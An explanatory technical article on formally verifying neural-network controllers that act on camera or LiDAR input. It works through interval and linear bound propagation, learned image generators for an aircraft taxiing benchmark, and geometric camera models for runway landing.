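# Verifying vision-based controllers by rendering sets of images from 3D scene models

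## Why a safety proof needs a model of the camera

A vision-based controller chooses its actions from camera images. Examples include lane-keeping systems in cars, landing systems for drones, and neural networks that steer an aircraft along a taxiway using a wing-mounted camera. Engineers test these controllers in simulators and in the field, but no finite number of runs can cover every possible starting position. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a vehicle starting anywhere in a stated range never enters an unsafe state, such as a position off the taxiway.

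Proving a vision-based controller safe is hard because the proof has to cover every image the camera could produce. If engineers know the vehicle's position only to within a metre, there are infinitely many such images. Abstract rendering is one way to cover them all. It starts from an explicit 3D description of the scene and a range of camera poses (positions and orientations), then computes constraints that every image from those poses must satisfy.

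### The control loop, and where state-based proofs stop

In their survey of the field, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, divide such a system into a sensor, a perception network, a controller and the vehicle's dynamics. One turn of the loop goes like this. The vehicle is in a state s, which for a taxiing aircraft might be its sideways distance from the centreline and its heading error. The camera turns that state into an image P(s). The network N turns the image into a command, either directly or by way of an estimate of the state. The equations of motion D then combine the old state and the command into the next state:

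s(t+1) = D( s(t), N(P(s(t))) )

Open-loop verification examines only the network N, to determine which outputs it can give for a stated set of inputs. Closed-loop verification covers the whole cycle over time, usually by computing a reachable set and checking that it contains no unsafe states. The reachable set is all the states the vehicle can get to from a given set of starting states.

Mature tools do this for controllers that receive state variables directly. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) names Verisig, POLAR and ReachNN, which all carry sets of states through the controller and the equations of motion, one time step at a time. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) treats this as the special case in which P is the identity,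 so the controller sees the state itself. The method fails with a real camera in the loop, because nobody has a formula for P. Better network verifiers do not solve this problem. Mitra and colleagues note that NNV 2.0 handles convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, but the user must still supply a model of the sensor's behaviour.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) explains why treating pixels as state variables, without modelling the camera, fails for an aircraft taxiing problem. A state-based controller there has two inputs, while the image-based one has 128, even after the designers shrink the picture to 8 × 16 grey pixels. The verification methods the paper builds on divide the input space into cells, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With ten intervals per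 input, there are 100 cells for the state and 10^128 for the image. Specifying the inputs is also a problem, because a range of sideways offsets is easy to write down, but nobody knows how to define "all images that look like a runway" as a region of pixel space.

Much of the work on network verification aims to prove that a network's output stays acceptable when each pixel of a given image varies by at most ε. This is a poor description of a moving camera. If the image shows a bright stripe, one pixel wide, on dark tarmac, a slight sideways movement shifts the stripe by one pixel, so one pixel falls from 1 to 0 and its neighbour rises from 0 to 1. Only ε = 1 covers that change, and with ε = 1 the set of allowed images contains every possible image, including random noise. In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025)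 similarly argue that a slight variation in camera angle can change every pixel, so a pixel-wise bound wide enough to include it is vacuous. Small values of ε leave out most of what the camera sees a moment later.

### Two ways to supply the images

One remedy is a learned generator, a neural network trained on example images to map a vehicle's state to a picture. Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to do this and connected its output to the controller's input. The result was a single network from a few state variables to a command, which state-based tools could analyse. The generator also takes latent inputs, numbers that represent whatever varies in the image apart from the state. Geng and colleagues object that these latents have no physical meaning, so the verifier must allow wide ranges for them and ends up covering far more images than the camera would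 produce. Their own generator has no latents, while Akinwande and colleagues keep them but tie each to a physical quantity. In all three designs, the proof applies to the images that the generator produces. Estornell and colleagues doubt that such a proof gives a true outer bound for the real system, because a learned model produces the image from the state.

The other remedy is an explicit scene model. This can be a set of known points and lines, a mesh of triangles, a cloud of coloured Gaussian blobs (splats), or a neural radiance field, which is a network that stores colour and density at each point in space. Image formation is then an explicit calculation that a verifier can bound step by step. Katz and colleagues remark that an exact geometric mapping from state to controller input often does not exist in complicated real scenes, and Geng and colleagues say that geometry-based bounds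 work well for runways and lanes but poorly in unstructured surroundings. Both criticisms apply more to hand-built geometry than to splats and radiance fields, which software reconstructs from photographs. But a reconstructed scene may differ from the place it depicts, which brings back some of the uncertainty of a learned model.

### From a point in the scene to a pixel

The standard camera model is the pinhole camera. First, the renderer expresses each scene point in the camera's own coordinates: it subtracts the camera's position T from the point's position and applies the camera's rotation R. The result is a triple (x, y, z), where x is the distance to the side, y the distance up or down and z the depth along the viewing direction. Light travels in a straight line through the pinhole onto an image plane at distance f, the focal length. Similar triangles then give the point's place in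 the image:

u = f·x/z,  v = f·y/z

Perspective projection divides by a point's depth z, so doubling the depth halves the point's offset from the centre of the image. This division also makes the projection nonlinear, and so harder to bound than a shift or a rotation of the picture.

Projection determines where a point appears in the image, but not whether something hides it. A rasterizing renderer projects every surface onto the image plane and compares depths where several surfaces cover the same pixel. A ray-casting renderer follows the line of sight from each pixel into the scene until it meets a surface. With opaque triangles, both methods give the pixel the colour of the nearest surface. Splats and radiance fields are partly transparent, so the renderer blends many contributions to each pixel, and those in front reduce the weight of those behind.

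When the camera pose is given as a range, the depth order can be uncertain. Suppose a grey triangle lies at a depth between 4 and 5 metres and a white one between 4.5 and 6 metres. From these ranges alone, either could be in front, so the bounds on the pixel must allow for both colours.

### Carrying a set through a calculation

Computing the exact set of images, or the exact reachable set, is typically intractable, so verifiers compute a sound over-approximation, which is a set guaranteed to contain every true outcome and possibly some that cannot occur. If this larger set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. If it contains one, the analysis is inconclusive, because the system may never be able to reach that state. Sampling under-approximates the set instead, so even a thousand rendered images cannot rule out an outcome that was not sampled.

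The simplest way to obtain such a set is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by a lower and an upper bound. To add two intervals, add their lower ends and add their upper ends. To divide one positive interval by another, divide the smallest numerator by the largest denominator and vice versa. Take a camera with f = 1 and a scene point whose sideways distance x lies in [0.9, 1.1] and whose depth z lies in [9, 11]. Then

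u lies in [0.9/11, 1.1/9], which is about [0.082, 0.122].

(A careful program would round outward, to 0.081 and 0.123. Rounding inward discards a sliver of true outcomes.)

If x and z vary independently, this interval is exact. But if the camera drives straight toward the point without turning, x and z shrink together, with x = z/10 throughout, and u stays at 0.1. Interval arithmetic still returns [0.082, 0.122], because it tracks the range of each variable but not the relation between them. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) write in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that interval bounds widen from layer to layer in deep networks because interval arithmetic ignores such dependencies.

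Linear bound propagation retains much of the link. Each intermediate quantity gets a lower and an upper bound that are linear functions of the inputs, where interval arithmetic has only constants. In the example, write w = 1/z. Over [9, 11] this curve lies below the chord between its end points and above its tangent at z = 10:

(20 − z)/100 ≤ w ≤ (20 − z)/99

The product u = x·w also needs linear bounds. Since x is at most 1.1 and w is at least 1/11, (1.1 − x)(w − 1/11) is never negative, and expanding it gives u ≤ 1.1w + x/11 − 0.1. Similarly, (x − 0.9)(w − 1/11) ≥ 0 gives u ≥ 0.9w + x/11 − 0.9/11. Substituting x = z/10 and the bounds on w gives two straight lines in z. Over the range of z, the lower line has a minimum of about 0.099 and the upper line has a maximum of about 0.104. This reduces the width of the interval for u from 0.040 to 0.005, though the true width is zero.

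Splitting the range also tightens the bounds. If the camera's path is cut in the middle, into pieces with z in [9, 10] and [10, 11], plain interval arithmetic on each piece gives a combined range of about [0.090, 0.111], roughly half the original width. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Gaussian splat scenes, states the general principle that any continuous function has piecewise linear bounds that become as tight as desired on small enough pieces. Sorting surfaces by depth is not continuous, so it needs separate treatment.

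### From an interval image to a command

An abstract image is a set of images described by constraints on pixel colours. The simplest kind, an interval image, gives each colour channel of each pixel a lower and an upper bound. The network has to accept this set in place of a single picture. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal and colleagues (2018) pass such sets, or boxes, through a network layer by layer. For a layer that computes Wp + b, they apply the layer to the centre of the box as usual and multiply its radius by |W|, the absolute values of the weights. They then apply the common activation function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged, to each end of the interval.

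Take an image of two grey pixels, p₁ in [0.2, 0.4] and p₂ in [0.5, 0.9]. The centres are 0.3 and 0.7, the radii 0.1 and 0.2. Let the layer have two neurons:

| Neuron | Centre | Radius | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ = p₁ − p₂ + 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.3 | [−0.4, 0.2] | h₁ in [0, 0.2] |
| a₂ = p₁ + p₂ − 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | [0.2, 0.8] | h₂ in [0.2, 0.8] |

If the steering command is h₂ − h₁, interval arithmetic puts it in [0, 0.8], but the true range is [0.2, 0.8]. The lower bound of 0 comes from pairing the smallest h₂ with the largest h₁, a combination that no single image produces.

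CROWN, the method of Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, applies linear bounds to the same problem. The second neuron is positive throughout, so ReLU leaves it unchanged and the bound is exact. The first is unstable, meaning that its input can have either sign. For an unstable neuron with input range [l, r], CROWN uses the chord r(a − l)/(r − l) as the upper line. The lower line has slope 1 if r is at least as large as |l| and slope 0 otherwise, whichever encloses less area. Here that gives 0 ≤ h₁ ≤ (a₁ + 0.4)/3. CROWN then works backward from the output, substituting one line after another until only pixels remain:

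(2p₁ + 4p₂ − 2.2)/3 ≤ command ≤ p₁ + p₂ − 0.5

The command lies between about 0.067 and 0.8 over the two pixel ranges. If safety requires a command above 0.05, these bounds prove the controller safe over those ranges, but the interval bounds do not.

CROWN gives up exactness for speed. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, while the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours on a network with 300. CROWN's successor, α,β-CROWN, adds branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller ones when the first bounds don't settle it. It won the field's annual competition in 2026, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

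An interval image bounds each pixel independently, so it loses the correlations between pixels, and even a perfect network verifier cannot recover them. In the stripe example, both pixels range over [0, 1], so the set includes a picture with two stripes and one with none. *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same main title that extends the method to radiance fields, lists among its limitations that its bounds ignore correlations between neighbouring pixels.

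### Fidelity, soundness and cost

Fidelity, one of three tests that apply to any camera model in a safety proof, is whether the model resembles the world. Akinwande and colleagues state that the guarantee holds for the real system to the extent that the model of sensor and scene is faithful. If a truck is parked beside the runway but missing from the mesh, the proof is valid only for a runway without the truck. The test applies equally to explicit scene models and learned generators. Bound propagation cannot establish fidelity, because the evidence has to come from comparison with real images.

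The computed set of images is sound if it contains every image that the model can produce. This is a mathematical property that can be proved without looking at a photograph. A method can have fidelity without soundness, as a photorealistic simulator with sampled poses does, or soundness without fidelity, as with exact bounds on a crude drawing. Soundness proofs also tend to assume real-number arithmetic, whereas computers round. Ladner and colleagues describe how this causes trouble even in judging a competition, where a counterexample very close to the boundary of a property can change from valid to invalid depending on the details of execution.

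Computing useful bounds takes time and memory. Smaller partitions give tighter image bounds, but halving the range in each of the six dimensions of a camera pose turns one problem into 64. Closed-loop proofs repeat the work at every time step, and the over-approximated set of states from one step becomes the starting set for the next. Loose image bounds early on can therefore enlarge the computed reachable set until it includes an unsafe state, and the proof fails even though the system is safe.

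## An aircraft taxiing proof that uses a learned image generator

Katz and colleagues applied their generator to a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan that taxies down a runway at 5 m/s, steered by a neural network that uses images from a camera on the right wing. They set out to prove that the aircraft never leaves the runway and that it moves toward the centre. Other researchers later reused the aircraft and generator, so it is fairly easy to see what each new method improved.

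### The aircraft and its controller

All the images come from the flight simulator X-Plane 11, so even the "true" pictures show a simulated runway. The original images are 200 × 360 colour pixels, according to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024). Katz and colleagues cropped each picture, converted it to greyscale, shrank it to 8 × 16 pixels in a way that brightens the runway markings, and shifted the pixel values to average 0.5.

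From this small picture the network estimates p, the sideways distance from the centreline in metres, and θ, the heading error in degrees. A fixed rule turns the two estimates into a steering angle:

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

If the aircraft is 5 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead, and the network estimates both correctly, the rule steers it back by 3.7°. The equations of motion are

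p ← p + vΔt sin θ,  θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ

where v is the speed, Δt the time step and L the 5 metres between the front and back wheels. With these values, a steering angle of 3.7° turns the aircraft by about 3.7° each second.

### Training the generator

A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator estimates the probability that a given image came from the training data. Katz and colleagues used a conditional GAN, in which both networks also receive the aircraft's state, p and θ, so the generator has to produce an image that matches that state. The training set contained 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of runway, with p between −11 and 11 metres and θ between −30° and 30°.

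The state omits the aircraft's distance along the runway, which determines whether a centreline dash is in view. Two latent inputs, each between −1 and 1, are meant to represent this variation.

The first generator was convolutional, but most verification tools of the time needed plain fully connected layers with ReLU. Katz and colleagues therefore trained two versions of a smaller replacement with four hidden layers of 256 units. The supervised version was trained to copy the convolutional generator's images pixel by pixel, with a small extra reward for fooling the discriminator. The adversarial version was trained only to fool the discriminator. It appeared to produce only views from between the dashes, a common GAN failure called mode collapse. A proof based on it would have omitted a large part of what the camera sees, so they used the supervised version.

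The controller is also a small fully connected network. The joined network takes four inputs, which are p, θ and the two latents. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues report that it has seven layers, all with ReLU activations.

### Steering bounds for 16,384 cells

Katz and colleagues divided each of the two state variables into 128 equal intervals, which gives 16,384 cells. If the grid spans the same range as the training data, each cell spans about 17 cm and 0.47°. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest steering angles the joined network could produce over all states in the cell and all allowed latents.

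They did this with a modified version of DeepZ, a tool that encloses each layer's possible outputs in a zonotope. A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of shared error terms, so it keeps some of the relation between neurons, as CROWN's linear bounds do. Branch and bound then tightened the result to within 0.0001 of the true extreme. The paper reports no run times.

The first results showed that the generator often produced images with visible defects when a latent was near the end of its range. The researchers therefore restricted both latents to the range from −0.8 to 0.8, which removes 36% of the latent square. They report that this reduced the generator's coverage of the training images only slightly, but the proof does not cover the removed images.

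The analysis next converts the steering bounds into a set of reachable cells. For example, suppose the tool finds steering angles between −4.5° and −3.0° for a cell with p in [4.98, 5.16] and θ in [0°, 0.47°]. The sine and tangent functions increase over the relevant range, so the extremes of the next state come from the extremes of the current one. After a one-second step, p lies in about [4.98, 5.20] and θ in about [−4.5°, −2.5°]. This rectangle overlaps ten cells, and the analysis treats every point in those cells as reachable.

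Given such a list of successors for every cell, the first property can be checked by searching a finite graph. A cell fails if it is more than 10 metres from the centreline or has a failing successor, and the algorithm repeats this rule until nothing changes. The remaining cells are safe for all time. They include every sideways position on the runway, provided the heading error is reasonably small. The runway cells that fail are near an edge and have the aircraft heading away from the centre, probably with no time to turn back. When ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues reproduced the analysis, 90% of cells passed.

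For the second property, the search runs forward in time from every position on the runway with a heading error below 10°. The reachable set shrinks and stops changing after 16 seconds. (ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, citing the later journal version, give 20 seconds.) Since the set then maps to itself at every later step, the aircraft stays in this small region near the centre indefinitely.

### Exactly what the proof covers

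The first result is that an aircraft starting in a safe cell never leaves the runway if, at every step t, the controller receives an image G(s(t), z(t)), where G is the generator and both latents are in [−0.8, 0.8]. The latents may change arbitrarily from one step to the next. In this respect the proof covers more than it needs to, since the dashes on a real runway pass at regular intervals.

Extending the result to the camera would require showing that, for each state, the generator can produce every image the camera might take, which is almost certainly false. With p and θ fixed, the generator has two free inputs, so its images form at most a two-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. A little sensor noise is enough to move a camera image off this surface. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their generator is unlikely to reproduce even the training images exactly.

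There is some evidence, though only from samples, that the gap is small in practice. The controller's estimates of p and θ scatter similarly on true and generated images, and simulated runs from nine starting positions look alike with either kind.

### The recall metric

To measure the gap more systematically, Katz and colleagues computed the Euclidean distance from each training image to the closest image that the generator can produce for the same state. This distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. They treated the search for the closest image as another optimisation problem for a network verification tool, which can find the minimum distance to within a tolerance, whereas sampling would find only the closest of the images tried. Recall is the fraction of training images that lie within a chosen distance of their closest generated image.

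A distance of 1 corresponds to turning one pixel from white to black. Spread evenly over all 128 pixels, it is a change of about 0.09 in each, which would be hard to notice. Katz and colleagues plot recall against the chosen distance and give no single value for either generator. The supervised network's distances are smaller and more tightly grouped than the adversarial network's. Its worst match, at a state near the limit of the training range, slightly shifts the angle of the runway's edge line. The adversarial network's worst match is missing large parts of the centreline dashes.

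The metric is good at exposing mode collapse, but it is weak evidence of how well the generator matches what the camera would see. It uses the generator's training images, which all come from one stretch of runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. It also measures distance between pixels, but safety depends on the difference in steering, and two images with similar pixels can still produce different steering commands.

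One fix would be to prove the controller safe for every generated image plus any noise up to distance r. The proof would cover every training image within r of a generated image, and recall would then be the share of the training data covered. Katz and colleagues list combining generated variation with noise as future work.

### Tighter analysis of the same generator

Katz's controller acts once per second, and between commands the aircraft rolls 5 metres. A faster controller would normally steer better, but ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found that it is much harder to verify. They ran a fixed-frequency version of the analysis at four rates, and the share of verified cells fell as the rate rose:

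| Control rate | Verified cells |
|---|---|
| 1 Hz | 90% |
| 2 Hz | 89% |
| 10 Hz | 76% |
| 100 Hz | 0% |

The grid causes this because a whole cell counts as reachable if the aircraft can reach any part of it. At 100 Hz, an aircraft with a heading error of 10° moves less than a centimetre sideways per step. But if it starts at the edge of its cell, it can cross into the neighbouring one, and the next step is then computed from the whole of that cell. The computed set can therefore spread by a cell width of 17 cm per step, or 17 metres per second.

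ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues avoided this by letting the controller act continuously. In each cell, they fitted a linear formula to the joined network's output and added an error margin to cover the difference. CORA, a standard reachability tool for differential equations, could then follow the motion over a whole time step without rounding to the grid in between. They verified 84% of cells this way.

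The 84% figure depends on the error margins being wide enough. The researchers tried to confirm the margins with α,β-CROWN and another verifier, nnenum, but for about 80% of cells neither tool could determine whether the margins held, even with a time limit of 12 hours for α,β-CROWN. Among the rest, most margins held and a few failed by around 5%. Widening all of them by 10% lowered the verified share only to 83%, but checking the wider margins gave similar results. The method therefore made the controller's timing more realistic but left the soundness argument incomplete, and it still used images from Katz's generator.

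In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems* (2025), Cai, Fan and Bak found two reasons the original analysis gives looser bounds than necessary. The first is that it loses the link between state and steering. In the worked example above, the lower bound on the new heading, −4.5°, pairs the smallest heading with the most negative steering angle, although the steering rule gives that angle at the largest heading. Cai and colleagues removed much of this error by analysing generator, controller and motion as one function, which preserves the link. The second is the rounding to whole cells after each step. They reduced this error by chaining several steps into one large network before rounding.

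On the taxiing problem, the original method's final reachable set is 2.75 times the size of the one Cai and colleagues compute. They also verified an emergency braking system whose generator has 24 times as many image outputs as the taxiing generator, and whose networks include convolutional and transformer layers. The original method could not prove any state safe in that system. However, the new verification problem is harder. The more accurate way of combining the parts needs an exact analysis of the network, which limits it to moderately sized networks with ReLU activations. Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that the tighter bounds do not reduce the gap between generated and real camera images.

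### An autoencoder in place of the GAN

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that learns to reduce an image to a few latent numbers and a decoder that learns to rebuild the image from them. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) joins such a decoder to a steering network, much as Katz and colleagues did with their generator. The greyscale images come from the driving simulator CARLA and measure 80 × 64 pixels, and the decoder has eight inputs.

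None of the eight is a vehicle state, so a user cannot check the controller for a car half a metre left of the lane centre. Instead, Parameshwaran and Wang grouped images by steering command, encoded each group, and took the convex hull of the encoded points (the smallest convex region containing them). They then used α,β-CROWN to check, for example, that every point in the region for right turns produces a right turn.

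All five properties held for both steering networks on clean images, and each check took between 0.37 and 0.82 seconds. Checks on images with altered brightness or added motion blur were about as fast, though some properties failed. The brightness checks took between 3.2 and 5.0 seconds when the researchers ran them on raw pixels, with a bound on each pixel. Much of the speedup comes from replacing 5,120 inputs with eight. The networks are also far closer to practical ones than Katz's, and one is ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network.

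The guarantee is narrower. The analysis is open-loop, so it cannot show that the car stays in its lane. Parameshwaran and Wang build their regions from a finite number of samples within two standard deviations of the mean. They therefore describe the regions as under-approximations and enlarge them slightly to compensate. They also assume that restoring an image barely changes the steering command, with a target of about 1%. A sound proof about the camera would need to bound that change for every image, including those outside the data set.

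### Removing the latent inputs

In *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a generator without latent variables, so each state maps to exactly one 96 × 96 greyscale image. Training penalises differences between the generated and true images, with extra weight on dark pixels because the objects that matter in their scenes are mostly darker than the background. Pixel distance is a weak measure of fidelity, so training also penalises differences between the controller's commands for the two images.

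The test cases for the method were three small control problems from OpenAI Gym: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), MountainCar (driving an underpowered car up a hill) and Pendulum (swinging a pendulum upright). For each problem, the verifier checks whether the system is in a goal region after 20 steps. It propagates star sets, which are linear transformations of a region defined by linear constraints, through the generator and the controller. Star sets pass through linear layers exactly and need over-approximation only at the activations.

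The more original part of the proof links the generator statistically to the simulator's images. Geng and colleagues ran the system from random starting states, once with the simulator's images and once with generated ones, and recorded the largest deviation between each pair of runs. They then used conformal prediction to turn these deviations into a bound. With 99 pairs, for instance, there is at least a 95% probability that the deviation for a new pair from the same distribution will be no larger than the 95th smallest recorded. Enlarging the final reachable set by this bound gives a guarantee, at that probability, about the system with the simulator's images.

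| | CartPole | MountainCar | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% deviation bound, GAN with latents | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 |
| 95% deviation bound, no latents | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 |
| Successful cells certified, generated images | 85% | 96% | 93% |
| Successful cells certified, after enlarging | 13% | 94% | 65% |
| Run time on 64 processor cores | 2.3 h | 1.5 h | 3.5 h |

A successful cell here is one from which 100 sampled runs with true images all reached the goal. The paper calls the certified share of these cells "recall", which differs from Katz's recall. It also reports F1 scores, which combine this share with the share of certified cells that are successful. The scores are 0.92, 0.98 and 0.96 for the three problems, compared with 0.87, 0.80 and 0.86 for a GAN with latents. The 0.80 is doubtful because the paper describes the GAN-based analysis as rejecting every MountainCar cell,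 but the figures in its results table, read in the same way as the others, would mean that it accepted every cell.

For CartPole, enlarging the reachable set by the deviation bound to account for true images removes most of the certified cells. The bound is 0.093, 16 times smaller than the GAN's, but small errors grow quickly when a pole is balancing. The 95% is also an average over random starting states, so the system could still fail nearly every time from some of them.

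Generators for these problems can omit the latents because the simulator draws only one image for each state. On Katz's runway, a dash may or may not be in view at the same p and θ. A generator without latents would have to produce the same image in both cases, unless its designers added the distance along the runway to the state.

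## Controllers verified with projective geometry alone

If a scene consists of a few known walls or lines, ordinary geometry is enough to compute the sensor reading from the vehicle's state, without training a generator. The remaining problem is to express that geometry in a form a verifier can handle. Network verifiers work best on linear functions and ReLUs, but a camera's equations divide by depth, and a pixel jumps from dark to bright when a line moves into it.

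### A laser scanner among polygonal obstacles

An early system avoids the division by using a laser scanner instead of a camera. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) considers a robot that moves on a flat floor among polygonal obstacles. Its LiDAR scanner sends out beams at equal angles and measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along each. A ReLU network turns these readings into a motion command, and the robot responds according to linear equations. The aim is to find starting states from which the robot never hits an obstacle.

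For each beam, the network receives the vector from the robot to the point the beam hits. Suppose a beam points due east at a wall along the line x + y = 10. From position (p, q) it hits the wall at (10 − q, q), so the vector is (10 − p − q, 0). This is an affine function of position, meaning a constant plus fixed multiples of p and q. The same holds for any straight wall, as long as the beam's direction never changes. Sun and colleagues therefore assume the scanner keeps a fixed heading, as a quadrotor can. If the robot turned, the tangent of the beam's angle would enter the formula and the function would no longer be affine.

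The formula also changes where the wall ends. Suppose its upper end is at (4, 6). An eastward beam from just below the line y = 6 hits the wall, while one from just above it passes the corner and hits whatever lies beyond. The border between the two cases is a line drawn west from the corner, opposite to the beam. Sun and colleagues draw such a line for every beam and every obstacle corner, stopping it at the first obstacle it meets. These lines divide the floor into polygons, called imaging-adapted. Within a polygon, each beam always hits the same known edge, so the whole LiDAR image is an affine function of position.

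With 12 obstacle corners, the partition has 137 polygons for 8 beams, 2,418 for 38 beams and 142,487 for 298 beams. The count grows roughly with the square of the number of beams, as expected for straight lines crossing in a plane. Computing the largest partition took 87 seconds.

The robot's state may also include quantities such as velocity, which the method cuts into small intervals. Each combination of a polygon and one interval per quantity is a node in a finite graph. An arrow from node A to node B means the robot can move from some point in A to some point in B in one step. The algorithm begins with arrows between all pairs and deletes those it can prove impossible.

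To test an arrow, the method uses a Boolean solver to propose a pattern of which ReLUs are active and which output zero. With the pattern fixed, the image, the network and the motion are all linear, so a convex solver can determine whether the move is possible. If the pattern is impossible, the convex solver returns a small set of conflicting constraints, which rules out many other patterns too. A network with 32 neurons has about 4.3 billion patterns, but only 11 could occur in one polygon, and finding them took 2.8 seconds. Reusing these conflicts cut the time to test an arrow for a three-layer network of 32 neurons from 389 seconds to 0.4 seconds.

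The last step removes every node from which the arrows can lead to an obstacle. Katz and colleagues later used the same kind of search on their taxiing grid. Sun and colleagues prove that the robot never collides if it starts in any of the remaining nodes. The step may also remove some safe states, because it removes a whole node if any point in it can reach an unsafe one.

This proof has no gap between the modelled and the ideal sensor, unlike a proof about generated images, because the affine formulas are exact. Its weakness is the amount of computation it needs. The largest partition has about 20 billion ordered pairs of polygons, and including velocity multiplies that number. Sun and colleagues reduce the work by grouping polygons, so that one test can delete the arrows into a whole group. The networks also have to be tiny. For a network with three hidden layers and 62 neurons, finding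 the possible patterns in a single polygon took three and a half hours. Sun and colleagues timed the partitioning, the search for patterns and the tests of single arrows, but they report no safe set for a complete floor plan.

### The image column of a runway corner

A camera on a landing aircraft brings back the division by depth. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, describe a runway by its two long edges, which are 40 metres apart and 3,000 metres long. Their camera produces images of 16 × 16 pixels, each either 0 or 1. Take the near left corner of this runway, 20 metres left of the centreline, and suppose for the sake of the example that the camera points straight along the runway and has a focal length of 100 pixel widths. If the aircraft is s metres to the right of the centreline and z metres short of the corner, the pinhole formula puts the corner at

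c = 8 − 100(20 + s)/z

pixel widths from the left edge of the image, where 8 is the middle.

Let s lie between −2 and 2 metres and z between 380 and 420 metres. Moving the aircraft to the right always moves the corner left in the image, and moving the aircraft back always moves the corner toward the middle. The extremes of c therefore come from two opposite corners of the range:

smallest: 8 − 100 · 22/380 ≈ 2.21  (s = 2, z = 380)
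largest: 8 − 100 · 18/420 ≈ 3.72  (s = −2, z = 420)

These bounds are exact apart from rounding, because s and z vary independently. With columns numbered from 0, the corner is in column 2 or column 3.

The two-point shortcut works for any mixed-monotone function, meaning one that can be written so that each input has only an increasing or a decreasing effect. Two evaluations bound such a function over a whole box of inputs. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023), in *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, show that the geometric model of a perspective camera is mixed-monotone. They use this property to design networks that estimate an aircraft's position relative to the runway with a certified limit on the error.

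Dividing both ranges in half gives four pieces:

| Range of c | z from 380 to 400 m | z from 400 to 420 m |
|---|---|---|
| s from −2 to 0 m | [2.73, 3.50] | [3.00, 3.72] |
| s from 0 to 2 m | [2.21, 3.00] | [2.50, 3.24] |

For an aircraft far away and to the left, the corner is certainly in column 3. For one close and to the right, it is in column 2, except at the single point where c is exactly 3. The other two pieces still allow both columns. Smaller pieces reduce the undecided area but never remove it, because some pieces of a rectangular grid always straddle the line 20 + s = z/20, where the corner changes column. Sun and colleagues' polygons avoid the equivalent problem because their borders follow the lines where the reading changes.

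### The camera as a ReLU network

In NNLander-VeriF, Santa Cruz and Shoukry build the camera itself as a ReLU network with hand-set weights and connect it to the controller, instead of bounding the pixels in this way. They object that researchers had tested learned substitutes for the camera only on samples. They propose continuing to design controllers from data, but verifying them with the older geometric models of machine vision.

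A ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function, so it cannot divide by z exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry remove the division by changing coordinates. They describe the aircraft by where the two ends of a runway edge appear in the image, (ζ₁, ζ₂) for the near end and (ζ₃, ζ₄) for the far end, instead of by its position and pitch. The conversion is reversible, so a property proved in the new coordinates also holds in the old ones.

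A pixel should be 1 if the line between these two image points crosses any of its four sides. Two line segments cross if the ends of each lie on opposite sides of the other. For a pixel side from A = (3, 5) to B = (3, 6), the formula reduces to 3 − ζ₁ for the near end of the runway edge and 3 − ζ₃ for the far end. Each expression is positive if that end is left of column 3 and negative if it is to the right. For any pixel side, these expressions are linear in the new coordinates because A and B are fixed. Checking whether A and B lie on opposite sides of the runway edge requires one nonlinear term, ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃, so Santa Cruz and Shoukry supply it as a fifth coordinate, ζ₅.

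ReLU neurons can compare the signs of two numbers using absolute values, because a and b have the same sign exactly when |a + b| − |a| − |b| = 0, and |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The full construction uses 68 neurons per pixel for each runway edge, or 17,408 neurons per edge for a 16 × 16 image. A 256 × 256 image would need almost 4.5 million neurons per edge.

According to the paper, this network produces the same images as the pinhole camera, but the two cannot match exactly everywhere. The camera's pixel jumps from 0 to 1 when the line enters it, while a ReLU network's output is continuous. The sign test returns 0 for equal signs and a value that moves gradually away from 0 for opposite signs. Turning this into 0 or 1 requires a threshold, which ReLUs can only approximate with a steep ramp. A rigorous version would have to bound the error on the ramp or feed the controller the unthresholded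 values both in verification and in flight.

### From the augmented network to a landing property

The closed-loop proof divides the image coordinates into 16³ = 4,096 cubes. For the centre of each cube, the method computes the controller's command and the aircraft's next state. Other states in the cube may lead to different commands, so the verifier must also bound how far their next states can be from that of the centre. The equations of motion give this bound from μ, the largest difference between the command at the centre and a command elsewhere in the cube.

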